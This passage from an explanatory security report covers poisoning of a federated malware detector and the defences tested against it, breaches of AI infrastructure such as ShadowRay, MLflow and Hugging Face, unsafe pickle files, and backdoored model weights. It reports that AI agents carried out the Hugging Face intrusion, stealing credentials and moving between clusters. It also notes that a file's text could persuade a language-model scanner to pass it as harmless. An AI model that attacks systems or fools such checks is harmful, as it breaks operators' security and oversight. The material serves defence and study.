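The most interesting attack makes the target pair look less unusual by reporting launches of other pairs that score even lower, rather than of the target itself. To move fshoster32.exe starting the Chrome browser from category 50 to category 30, the researchers found 616 unrelated pairs with lower scores and reported a total of 9,047 launches of them, about 15 each. These made up 0.04% of all launches in the model, which was enough to put the target above the 0.01th percentile, where category 30 begins.

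By the same logic, getting a pair into category 10 takes about 1% of all launches, and category 1 takes about 10%, or more than 2 million. The researchers moved a second pair from category 40 to 10 with 345,466 launches, almost four times an average client's normal daily total. But one honest client had reported 5,610,402 launches, a quarter of everything in the model, and an attacker on that machine could easily have hidden the attack's launches. Kirichenko and colleagues mention software development as one innocent reason for such numbers, because it can involve launching thousands of short-lived programs.

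### Checking each contribution

Validity checks are the easiest defence to implement. An honest client never reports a negative number of launches, so the aggregator can reject any table that contains one. This stops the attack that uses negative counts, but not the other two, which use only possible counts.

Another proposal gives every client equal weight by having each one report the fraction of its launches that each pair accounts for. The client with a quarter of all launches then gets 1/247 of the influence, or 0.4%, so it can no longer dominate through volume alone. However, that share is still ten times what the attack on the Chrome pair needed, and every fake client now gives the attacker another full share. When Marchal and colleagues tried equal weights on a larger group of clients and also discarded the highest 10% of reported values, a single attacker still got four of five suspicious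 pairs into the most ordinary category. Equal weights can even help the attacker, because they shrink the large honest contributions that would otherwise outweigh the invented launches.

The aggregator might also discard any table that differs greatly from the others or from the global model. Both ideas assume that honest clients resemble each other, but when the researchers plotted the scores of four honest clients, they found four completely different shapes. A rule strict enough to catch 9,047 odd launches would also have discarded tables from many honest clients.

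Comparing clients with their own past looked more promising, because the same 9,047 launches that are hard to notice in a model of 22 million make up about a tenth of an average client's daily total. When the researchers added the invented launches to a client that normally reported 93,423, its new table often differed clearly from its earlier one, but an attack that needed only a few hundred launches was still hard to see. The comparison also fails if the attacker controlled the client from the beginning or changes its reports slowly enough. Marchal and colleagues later judged the method too resource-intensive for their purpose, since the aggregator would have to keep a history for every client and retrain often on tens of thousands of clients.

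Finally, strong authentication makes fake clients harder or more expensive to create, for instance by requiring a paid licence or a secret signing key for each one. It can't detect when an attacker has taken over a real client, and some services can't use it because they promise their users anonymity. Researchers have proposed recognising fake clients by the similarity of their updates, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that an inventive attacker can make the updates differ.

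### Combining updates so that outliers count for less

Robust aggregation combines client updates using a formula that limits the effect of extreme values, so the aggregator doesn't have to decide which clients to trust. Suppose five clients send updates for a single parameter, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, and the last comes from an attacker. The mean is 10.8, far from the honest clients' average of 1.0. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.03.

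Krum, a rule from 2017, picks the update with the closest neighbours. If up to *f* of *n* clients may be malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest total. With five clients and one attacker, it uses each update's two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 has a total of 0.01 and the attacker's update of 50 has a total of about 4,792, so Krum chooses 1.0. In a model with millions of parameters, median and trimmed-mean rules combine the clients' values for each parameter separately, whereas Krum picks one client's entire update.

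All three rules stop a clumsy attacker, but a careful one sends a value within the normal spread, and the damage then depends on how wide that spread is. In the table, the four honest updates always average 1.0, but they are close together in the first two columns of numbers (0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1) and far apart in the last (0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8).

| Rule | Close together, attacker sends 50 | Close together, attacker sends 1.1 | Far apart, attacker sends 1.8 |
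|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 1.8 |

When honest clients differ, the robust rules do worse against the careful attacker than the plain mean. Krum does worst, because the attacker has copied the highest honest value and two identical updates look like a consensus. Even a 3% pull matters if it goes in the same direction at every retraining, so with robust aggregation, as with any other defence against gradual poisoning, new models need to be compared with old ones.

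Marchal and colleagues tested several of these rules, though not Krum, on the launch detector. They used tables from 3,149 clients and tried to disguise five suspicious pairs by reporting extra launches of them. The five pairs started in categories 6 and 7, which this report numbers from 1 to 10. For each rule, the table below shows how many of the five pairs ended up in category 1 or 2, and how many categories the rule moved ordinary pairs on average when nobody was attacking.

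| Rule | One attacker | Five attackers | Ten attackers | Average shift without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none (the baseline) |
| Equal weights, highest 10% cut | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, highest 10% cut | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested | not measured |
| Trimmed mean, highest 50% cut | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.13 |
| Median | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.92 |

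The median failed against five attackers among more than 3,000 clients because the pairs that matter to the detector are so rare. A median should withstand attackers making up almost half of the values it is taken over, but only one to five honest clients reported each target pair, so a handful of attackers made up the majority of the clients reporting it. The one pair that survived five attackers was reported by five honest clients, and a sixth attacker would have been enough to defeat it. Counting every client that didn't report a pair as a zero wouldn't help. Most pairs occur on fewer than ten clients, so the median for nearly every pair would be zero, and the detector could no longer tell a rare but harmless pair from one that had never occurred.

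No rule fully protected against the attack that reports unrelated pairs, even with a single attacker, because often nobody else had reported those pairs. The robust rules also did harm when there was no attack. The median and the stricter trimmed mean moved some pairs by as many as five categories, so a pair that should raise an alarm could look ordinary.

These results apply to data in which most clients submit nothing about most items. Marchal and colleagues expect the same of recommendation systems and most anomaly detectors that learn without labels. The bank's detector has similar gaps in its data because only a few customers shop at any one small merchant. In a neural network, every client usually sends a value for every parameter, so rare items are less of a problem. However, differences between clients' data still leave the attacker the room seen in the example with 1.8.

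### Telling poisoning from drift

SHERPA's researchers got better results from a detector that inspects each client's table before the aggregator adds it in. For each of the nine suspicious categories, the detector computes the share of the client's launches that fall into the category and the share that come from the category's most frequent pair. These 18 numbers are more comparable between clients than the tables themselves. An office computer and a server run different programs, but on both, launches in the rarest categories are normally a tiny share of the total. In one test, the most frequent pair in category 6 typically accounted for about 0.001% of an honest client's launches, but for 1% to 10% after an attack that added 1,630 launches.

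The detector, EE-detection, uses a statistical method called the elliptic envelope to draw a boundary around the 18 numbers from honest clients, and rejects whatever falls outside it. In every test on 1,000 poisoned tables, it caught all of them. When the attacker divided the invented launches among 50 clients, it missed one table in one of the five cases and none in the others. AUROR, an older method that sorts clients into two clusters and treats the smaller one as malicious, caught only 7 and 8 of the 50 in two of the five cases. It also wrongly rejected 568 of the 3,149 honest clients. AUROR's developers had reported perfect detection on pictures of handwritten digits and traffic signs, with 10% to 30% of clients malicious. Clustering works less well when there are only a few attackers, because the smaller cluster then fills up with unusual but honest clients.

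The team also ran EE-detection for three months in 2020 on more than 40,000 tables a day, to see whether ordinary drift would set it off. They trained it once, in June, and left it unchanged from July to October while users installed software and went on holiday. It rejected between 0.05% and 0.2% of tables a day, with no upward trend. Staff can investigate 20 to 80 rejected tables a day, and the researchers looked closely at 20 of the clients that it rejected repeatedly:

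- nine were servers or computers running rare but harmless software
- three were busy installing new software, updating it or troubleshooting
- four were installing the detector's own software for the first time or had nothing unusual about them
- two were undergoing a security test
- one belonged to someone who was apparently analysing malware
- one was malfunctioning, and launched the same program over and over again

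None of the contributors was an attacker, but there was good reason to exclude some of them from the aggregation. A model that learns from machines undergoing a security test learns to accept an intruder's behaviour as normal.

The low rejection rate and the perfect detection of invented target launches come from different settings of contamination, a parameter that controls how tightly the boundary fits. For the attack that adds launches of the target pair, Marchal and colleagues set it to 0.05, which wrongly rejected 6.1% of honest tables in a separate test. At 40,000 tables a day, that would be about 2,400 wrong rejections. The three-month trial used 0.001. At that setting, the detector missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned tables in a smaller test with nine attacks, and an attacker who can find out which tables pass needs only one. The researchers wrote the attacks as well as the features meant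 to expose them, and they did not test an attacker who knew the 18 features and kept each one just inside the boundary.

Leaving the detector unchanged for months also has a security benefit, because an attacker gets few chances to poison the detector itself. This works only if the features stay stable while honest behaviour changes, and the team needed a large collection of honest data to find such features.

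A sudden rise in €200 payments at one shop could be drift or poisoning, and the bank may not be able to tell which from the numbers alone. Drift usually has a cause the bank can check, such as a sale or a new product, and tends to appear among unconnected customers. Poisoning has to come from accounts the gang controls, so the bank can check how old those accounts are, whether they share devices, and whether the change disappears when it retrains the model without them. But a gang with many old accounts can imitate a popular sale. In doubtful cases, the bank can keep last week's model in service and have staff phone some of the customers.

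### When the aggregator can't see individual updates

Detectors and robust rules need access to each client's update. Many federated systems deliberately hide individual updates from the aggregator, because an update can leak private details of the client's data. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the clients with updates of 0.9 and 50 share the secret number 700, the aggregator receives 700.9 and −650. Neither figure reveals the update behind it, but they add up to 50.9, the correct total. With all five clients, the aggregator can work out that the updates add up to 54 and average 10.8. That average may suggest that something is wrong, but the aggregator can't compute a median or identify which client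 sent the 50.

The launch detector's simple sum would work well under secure aggregation, but its defences would fail. EE-detection needs each client's table, which secure aggregation hides. Even the check for negative counts would fail, so the attack that was easiest to stop would become possible again. Having clients compute the 18 features themselves wouldn't help, because a compromised client could report false ones.

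As a partial remedy, each client can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update lies within a permitted range, without revealing the value. If the range runs from 0 to 2, the proof keeps out the 50 and any negative count, but lets the careful attacker's 1.8 through. Such proofs also take computing time, which matters on phones.

Another approach is to divide the clients into groups and reveal only each group's total. With 1,000 clients in 100 groups of ten, the aggregator can take the median of the 100 totals without seeing any individual client's update. However, one attacker corrupts the total for a whole group. Fifty attackers are only 5% of the clients, but if they land in 50 different groups, they corrupt half of the totals and the median no longer protects the model. Smaller groups reduce this risk but give honest clients less privacy.

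How much inspection a system should give up depends on who its clients are. Five banks that train a joint fraud detector know each other, so fake members are not a concern, and they have strong reasons to hide their updates from competitors. They could agree to disclose their secret numbers for a round if the joint model starts to let frauds through. Two banks know each number, so a bank that lied about one would contradict the other bank that knows it. A service with free registration can't rely on such an agreement, because an attacker can abandon the accounts.

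## Protecting stored data and the clusters that process it

Limits on contributors restrict what a gang can achieve by making payments, but they don't stop an intruder from editing the bank's label table or copying the whole data lake.

The software that stores and processes big data is often easier to break into than a company's other systems. Many of these tools were first developed for private networks where every user was a colleague. Hadoop, an early system for spreading data over many computers, accepts whatever username a client supplies unless an administrator turns on stronger checks. Clusters are also designed to run code that users submit, so an outsider who can reach one may be able to run malicious code without finding a bug.

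Copying data makes the problem worse because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. A single card payment at the bank may sit in the stream, the data lake, the feature table, a backup, an error log and an analyst's notebook. The programs that move data between these places need passwords, and engineers often use the same password for many programs because issuing separate ones takes more work.

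### How intruders get in

Some databases are open to anyone on the internet. In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud security firm, found one that belonged to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. It ran on ClickHouse, software for analysing large volumes of records, and held more than a million log lines with chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. It required no password, and visitors had full control of its operations, which normally includes changing and deleting records as well as reading them. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz contacted it.

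Most data lakes run on object storage, which keeps files of any kind under web-style addresses. An administrator can make a whole store public with one wrong setting, or share a link that contains an access token. The link works for anyone who has it, and the store's owner may not know who that is.

The bank's payments arrive through a message stream, which holds incoming records in order for other programs to read. Apache Kafka, the best-known tool for this, accepts unencrypted connections without a login by default. With those settings, an intruder on the bank's network could watch every payment as it happens or write invented payments into the stream. The intruder needs no card, account or shop to do this, so checks on how many accounts a gang controls would not help.

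Some data formats can carry instructions or point to other files, and the program that opens them may act on these. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for other developers, was attacked this way in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets and ran code on a worker machine. The company first described both flaws as ways of running code. Elastic, which makes security software, used Hugging Face's later timeline to trace one of them to HDF5, a format for large numerical datasets that lets a file refer to data stored outside it. The intruder used that flaw to read files on the worker.

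From that worker, the intruder took over the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It also reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages.

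Data scientists explore data in notebooks, which are web pages that mix text with code and run the code on a server. Anyone who can open a running notebook can usually run commands with its owner's access. Jupyter, the most common notebook software, requires a secret token by default, but some administrators switch this off for convenience. Saved notebooks are also a risk because they contain the output of earlier commands. An analyst who prints ten rows of the label table and emails the notebook to a colleague has made another copy of those payments.

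### The dispute over Ray

A job scheduler decides which computers in a cluster run which program. Ray, an open-source framework that does this for many AI systems, has an interface for submitting jobs. Attackers found many Ray clusters where anyone on the internet could use this interface without logging in.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of the security company Oligo described how a group exploited this in late 2025. The group sent Ray servers a job whose only command was to contact an address that the group monitored. Any server that did so was open to attack. The attackers then used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They mostly mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice.

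On some clusters, they also found much more valuable things, including cloud credentials and the password to a production database. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first report in March 2024. Only some of these servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys.

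Owners had no patch to install because Ray's maintainers disputed that this was a flaw. They argued that Ray is supposed to run the code users submit and belongs in a "strictly-controlled network environment" that the user has to provide. Lumelsky and Elbaz partly agree, writing that the attackers simply used Ray's features as designed, but they object that many users never follow that warning. Disputed flaws like this one can leave a company exposed even if it keeps all its software up to date.

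The maintainers are right that a cluster patched to stop running code would be useless. But a compulsory login would have stopped most of these attacks, because they depended on anonymous strangers submitting jobs. Without a login, a single firewall mistake is enough to give an attacker control of the whole cluster. Oligo recommends a firewall, a proxy that adds a login in front of Ray's dashboard, and a free tool from Ray's developers that checks for open ports.

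Ray has also had undisputed flaws. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting a separate code-injection bug. Federal agencies had three days to patch Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

Requiring a login does not always keep attackers out. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a company that used Kestra, a scheduler for data workflows. The attackers probably bypassed Kestra's login through a flaw in the software. They submitted a workflow that opened a command line on a worker. That worker could control Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, so the attackers could inspect the settings of the other containers, where engineers often keep passwords. They then installed a cryptocurrency miner. After this and two similar cases, Microsoft advised keeping management interfaces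 off the internet and replacing any credentials that an exposed service held.

### A flaw in an experiment tracker

An experiment tracker records the data, settings and results of each training run, and often includes the model registry. MLflow is one of the most widely used. In August 2026, attackers began using a flaw in it to steal cloud credentials.

A program on a rented cloud machine can get temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address that outsiders can't reach. MLflow can send notifications to a web address that a user registers, and it has a function for testing that address. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, the server checked the registered address but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore register a harmless-looking address that redirected the server to the metadata service,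 and the test function would return the service's reply, including the credentials, to the attacker.

Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that MLflow's default server offered all this without a login, and that attacks began within hours of the flaw being given a catalogue number. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, but an operator whose server was exposed also has to find out which credentials it could obtain and replace them.

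In the week of 17 to 23 August, CISA added nine flaws to its list of those under active attack, including the two in Ray and MLflow, according to *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026), a summary by Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC. Attackers have also learned how these tools work inside. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on decoy AI services, in which attackers adapted their tools to each service. Decoys are open on purpose, so they are better evidence of attackers' interest than of how often real companies get hacked.

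### Why write access can be worse than theft

Most of these attackers wanted passwords or computing power, but many could probably have altered data too. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software packages were clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove the attackers lacked write access. A company can compare a package with a known good copy, but if it has no such copy of a dataset, it may never find out whether someone changed a few rows.

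Suppose the bank's feature table holds 5 million payments, of which 2,000 are late-night gift-card purchases of €150 to €200. Customers reported 400 of these as fraud, so a well-fitted model gives such a purchase a score of about 0.2. The bank blocks anything that scores 0.1 or more. An intruder who can edit labels needs to change only 201 of the 400 "fraud" labels to "honest". That leaves 199 frauds among 2,000 purchases, and the score falls just below 0.1.

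Without write access, the gang would have to add 2,001 purchases that nobody reports, bringing the total to 4,001 purchases, 400 of them frauds. The added purchases would cost at least €300,000, even if the bank let them all through.

The 201 altered labels are 0.004% of the table, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. If the bank takes its test labels from the same table, the altered ones will make the faulty model look correct. Testing on a fixed set of known frauds helps only if the bank stores that set somewhere the intruder can't write.

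An intruder with write access to stored features can affect a model's output immediately, without waiting for the next training run. For example, if the query interface looks up each customer's usual spending in a stored table, an intruder who raises one figure from €40 to €400 makes a €400 payment look ordinary.

Theft can do more damage than alteration in other cases. The bank can restore altered labels from a clean copy once it notices them, but it can't make stolen payment histories private again. Whether theft or alteration is worse for a given table depends on how private its contents are and how long an alteration would go unnoticed.

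### Restricting access

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, lists ten practices for protecting the data used in AI systems. It is most specific about keeping data authentic and refers readers to older standards for general security. Microsoft's advice is more useful for protecting the servers.

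The bank should start with an inventory of every database, file store, stream, notebook server, scheduler and tracker, with an owner for each. It should also scan its own network addresses from outside, because staff may have forgotten or never reported a test server. The scans have to continue because the inventory goes out of date whenever somebody starts a new notebook server.

The bank next isolates these services by moving them to a private network and, as Microsoft recommends, blocking outgoing connections except those to an approved list of services. The private network would have kept ShadowRay's attackers from submitting jobs. Outgoing connections are harder to control, because many engineers need GitLab and GitHub for their work, and the attackers delivered their programs through first one and then the other. Isolation also can't keep out an attack that arrives in a file the service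 is supposed to accept, as happened at Hugging Face. Machines that open outsiders' files should hold as few passwords as possible and have no direct route to the rest of the cluster.

Every request should need authentication, even inside the private network. The NSA guidance recommends this approach, known as zero trust, under which being on the internal network gives no special rights. Authentication doesn't keep out attackers who exploit a flaw in the software that checks logins, as in Kestra, or who have an employee's password.

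Least privilege limits what a successful login is worth. Each person or program gets only the access its job requires, with separate roles for reading and writing. At the bank, the roles could look like this:

| Person or program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Stream loader | Payment stream | New files in the data lake |
| Feature program | Data lake | New rows in the feature table |
| Complaints system | Payments that customers dispute | New label entries |
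| Training cluster | Features and labels | New versions in the model registry |
| Analysts | A masked copy of the feature table | Their own notebooks |

The masked copy has realistic invented names and account numbers in place of the real ones, a technique the NSA guidance also recommends. Nobody listed in the table may change an existing row. To correct a label, the complaints system adds a new entry that supersedes the old one and keeps both.

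An intruder who takes over the complaints system can still add false labels, because that system needs permission to add labels. Roles also fail if the software doesn't enforce them everywhere. Exploit Intel's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* describes an earlier MLflow flaw in the routes for uploading large files in parts. The server didn't check whether a user had rights to a particular file, so one user could overwrite another's stored models.

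Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them if they are stolen. In another case that Microsoft investigated, attackers broke into LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to language models. They found the address and password of its database in the program's settings and used them to copy records of keys for AI services. Such keys typically work until someone revokes them, whereas a managed secret store can issue credentials that expire after an hour.

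In an hour, a prepared attacker can move 450 gigabytes out of the network at one gigabit per second, almost twice the size of the archive in the ShadowRay case. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, points out that the credentials exposed by MLflow's flaw were temporary. An attacker could repeat the request when they expired. Short lifetimes help most after the operator has fixed the flaw, because stolen credentials then stop working even if nobody knows they were stolen.

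### Keeping data private and detecting changes

Encryption protects data from people who get hold of a disk or intercept a connection but don't have the key. The NSA guidance recommends AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data and an encrypted protocol such as TLS for data in transit. Neither would stop an intruder who uses a valid database account, because the database decrypts records for every authorised request. Encryption would have done little to protect DeepSeek's chat histories if its database had decrypted them for every visitor.

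The bank can detect alterations by signing each version of a dataset. Suppose the complaints department finishes the label file for 3 March, and the bank signs its hash. On 5 March, an intruder changes one label from "fraud" to "honest". The file no longer matches the signed hash, so the training cluster rejects it. The NSA guidance recommends such a check before every training run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database. Anyone who legitimately revises the data should sign the new version.

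A signature can't expose records that were already false when the bank signed them, such as 300 fraudulent payments that the gang made from its own accounts in February and never reported. It also can't expose false labels that a bribed clerk enters before the signing. The signature would still help an investigation, because it proves which labels the bank had on 3 March and who vouched for them.

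The training cluster must check that a signed file is current as well as that its signature is valid. Otherwise, an intruder could replace today's label file with January's, which has a valid signature but lacks the frauds reported since. The signed record needs a version number or date, and the cluster needs a way to identify the latest version. The bank must also keep the signing key away from the servers that hold the data. A hardware security module can keep an intruder from copying the key, but someone who controls a program with permission to use the module can still use it to sign false data.

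The bank can record the history of its datasets in an append-only provenance log, to which programs can add entries but whose old entries nobody can change unnoticed. A simple way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*(*n*) = hash(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1)).

If an intruder changes entry 40, *h*(40) changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the bank should send the newest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every night. The intruder can't change the auditor's copy, so it will no longer match the log's recomputed hash for the same entry.

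A log shows who added a batch of data and when, but not whether the data is true. To help with that, the NSA guidance suggests a rule of thumb that slow changes in a system's data are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. But if a gang poisoned the model gradually, its changes would pass as drift. The bank can use the rule to decide which alarms to investigate first, but should not dismiss a change merely because it is slow.

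Append-only records conflict with deletion. The bank may be legally required to erase a former customer's payment records, and the NSA guidance acknowledges that operators may need to remove old material. The bank can keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the payment records where they can be deleted. But someone who knows the customer's account number could work out a payment from a plain hash by trying every plausible amount, shop and date until the hash matches. The bank can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each payment record before hashing it, and destroying that number when it deletes the record.

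The guidance lists overwriting, block erasure and cryptographic erasure as ways to wipe the drives themselves. In cryptographic erasure, the bank destroys the encryption key, which makes every copy of the data encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including backups. Copies that someone has already decrypted, such as rows in a notebook or on a thief's computer, remain readable. A model trained on the payments may also retain traces of them.

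### Processing data on machines that others control

Ordinary programs must decrypt data before working on it, and whoever administers the machine can usually read it then. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a hardware feature meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the program and its data in a protected area, encrypts them when writing them to memory, and blocks access by other software, including the operating system.

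The data's owner needs to know that the enclave is running the right program. In a step called remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. The owner checks that the hash matches that of the program it approved before sending the decryption key for its data.

An enclave could help the five banks with their joint fraud detector, where secure aggregation rules out medians and outlier checks. It could decrypt the updates and apply those defences inside its protected area, then release only the combined model, so no bank would see another's update.

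Enclaves have known gaps. A machine's operator can often see which parts of memory a program uses and how long each step takes, and can sometimes work out secrets from these patterns. Flaws in the processor can expose data more directly. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, read secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves by exploiting the way processors run some instructions ahead of time. Attacks demonstrated in 2025, such as Battering RAM and TEE.fail, defeated Intel and AMD enclaves using cheap devices connected between a server's processor and its memory. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products protect against. Enclaves therefore protect much better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest employee at the data centre.

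Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs or that its data can be trusted. If a bank sends a poisoned update, the enclave will process it as programmed and keep it confidential. The machine's operator can also switch the enclave off, or give it an old copy of its stored data after a restart. To detect an old copy, the banks need a counter that the operator can't turn back, which one bank could keep on its own premises.

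## Checking models, datasets and software made by others

Access rules and signed logs protect what the bank stores, but other people made much of it. To build its model of genuine and fake shops, the bank would probably download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection of pages or pictures. It would then train that model further on examples of shops. This saves a lot of computing, but makes the bank dependent on people it has never met.

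A pretrained model usually arrives as a folder. The largest file holds the weights, the parameters set during training. The folder also contains configuration files that describe how the weights fit together, and sometimes Python code that the model needs in order to run. A dataset may come with a loading script, a program that fetches and rearranges the records. A software package often installs dozens of other packages that it depends on. Anyone who publishes one of these, or takes over the publisher's account, can affect the bank's system.

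Some files run code as soon as a program opens them, which can give an attacker control of the machine. Other files are safe to open but contain weights with a backdoor that makes the shop model approve any page carrying the trigger. A safer file format removes the danger of hidden code but not of a backdoor.

### Files that run code when opened

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads a pickle file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions. Some only put numbers into a list, but others import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Pickle allows this because a saved object can be almost anything, including a network layer that a library has to construct with its own function. By default, it doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that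 passes commands to the operating system, and the commands run while the model is loading.

Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the program that reads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the format has also undergone independent security audits.

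*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several file formats besides pickle that can carry code, including joblib, dill, HDF5 and ONNX. But almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through ONNX.

Two studies measured how common pickle files are in Hugging Face repositories with about 1,000 or more downloads a month. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories of any age. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure suggests that new models mostly use safer formats, but it doesn't show that older pickle files have been removed. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle model, published by OpenAI,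 had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the same repository. In the 2025 study, repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million. An engineer who sees a safetensors file on the model's page should still check which file the software loads.

PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, can still load old pickle files, but it restricts what they can do. Its weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, lets a file call only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that this loader would reject. Some libraries, including the text-processing library flair, switch the restriction off for this reason. Engineers who load a flair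 model in the documented way therefore lose PyTorch's protection.

Safetensors doesn't make the rest of the folder safe either. If the engineer allows Python code in the folder to run, it can do anything the engineer's account can do. Rankiteo, a website that collects incident reports, also lists a flaw from February 2026 that attackers could exploit through a model's configuration file to expose cloud credentials.

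### What scanners miss

A model scanner searches a pickle file for the names of suspicious functions without loading the file. Hugging Face runs one called PickleScan on the models it hosts. Scanning is difficult because harmless models use some of the same functions as attacks. For example, attackers can exploit getattr, which retrieves part of an object by name, but ordinary image-recognition models from the YOLO family also need it to load.

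Qin and colleagues studied 8,859 pickle files with scan results. Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. If a third of files carry a warning and even the most serious warnings are usually wrong, engineers will probably learn to ignore them.

Scanners also miss real attacks. Frameworks can unpack models from several kinds of archive, and a scanner that searches fewer places than the framework misses dangerous instructions hidden in the others. In other cases, an early instruction changes what a later one refers to, so the dangerous function's name doesn't appear where the scanner checks for it.

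Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner, DITTO, with three common ones on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The last two columns of the table cover only the files each scanner managed to scan.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
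| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Leaving out failed scans makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes seven malicious files that none of the three tools could scan. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe and failed to scan about nine others, so it caught about 76 of the 92. An operator should treat a failed scan as a reason to reject the file.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If ten out of 10,000 pickle files were malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would raise about 2,870 false alarms and DITTO about 70, so staff could investigate all of DITTO's alarms.

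DITTO follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then has a language model judge whether the risky steps look like normal loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were harmless demonstrations, such as a command that prints a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Attackers could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. DITTO withstood one preliminary test of this kind, which is too little evidence to rely on.

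### Backdoors in the weights

Suppose a gang trains a model for classifying web pages to treat any page with the words "Norvane Certified Merchant" as a genuine shop, then publishes the pretrained model in safetensors format. Like the file of a harmless model, its file contains no code, only perhaps 100 million numbers, so a scanner that looks for function names can't find anything wrong. In a simple model with one weight per word, somebody might notice an enormous weight for "Norvane", but in a neural network many weights together produce the response to those words, and the same weights help to classify ordinary pages. A signature doesn't help either, because it is equally valid whether the gang signed its own model or secretly poisoned an honest publisher's training data.

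Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model works normally on pages without the trigger. Testing every possible three-word trigger would take about 4,000 years at 1,000 tests a second, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Further training on the bank's own pages may not remove the backdoor, since few of those pages are likely to contain the trigger. Researchers have developed methods that search for signs of a backdoor in a model's behaviour or internal activity, but these involve much more than scanning a file.

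### Stolen names, altered packages and a break-in

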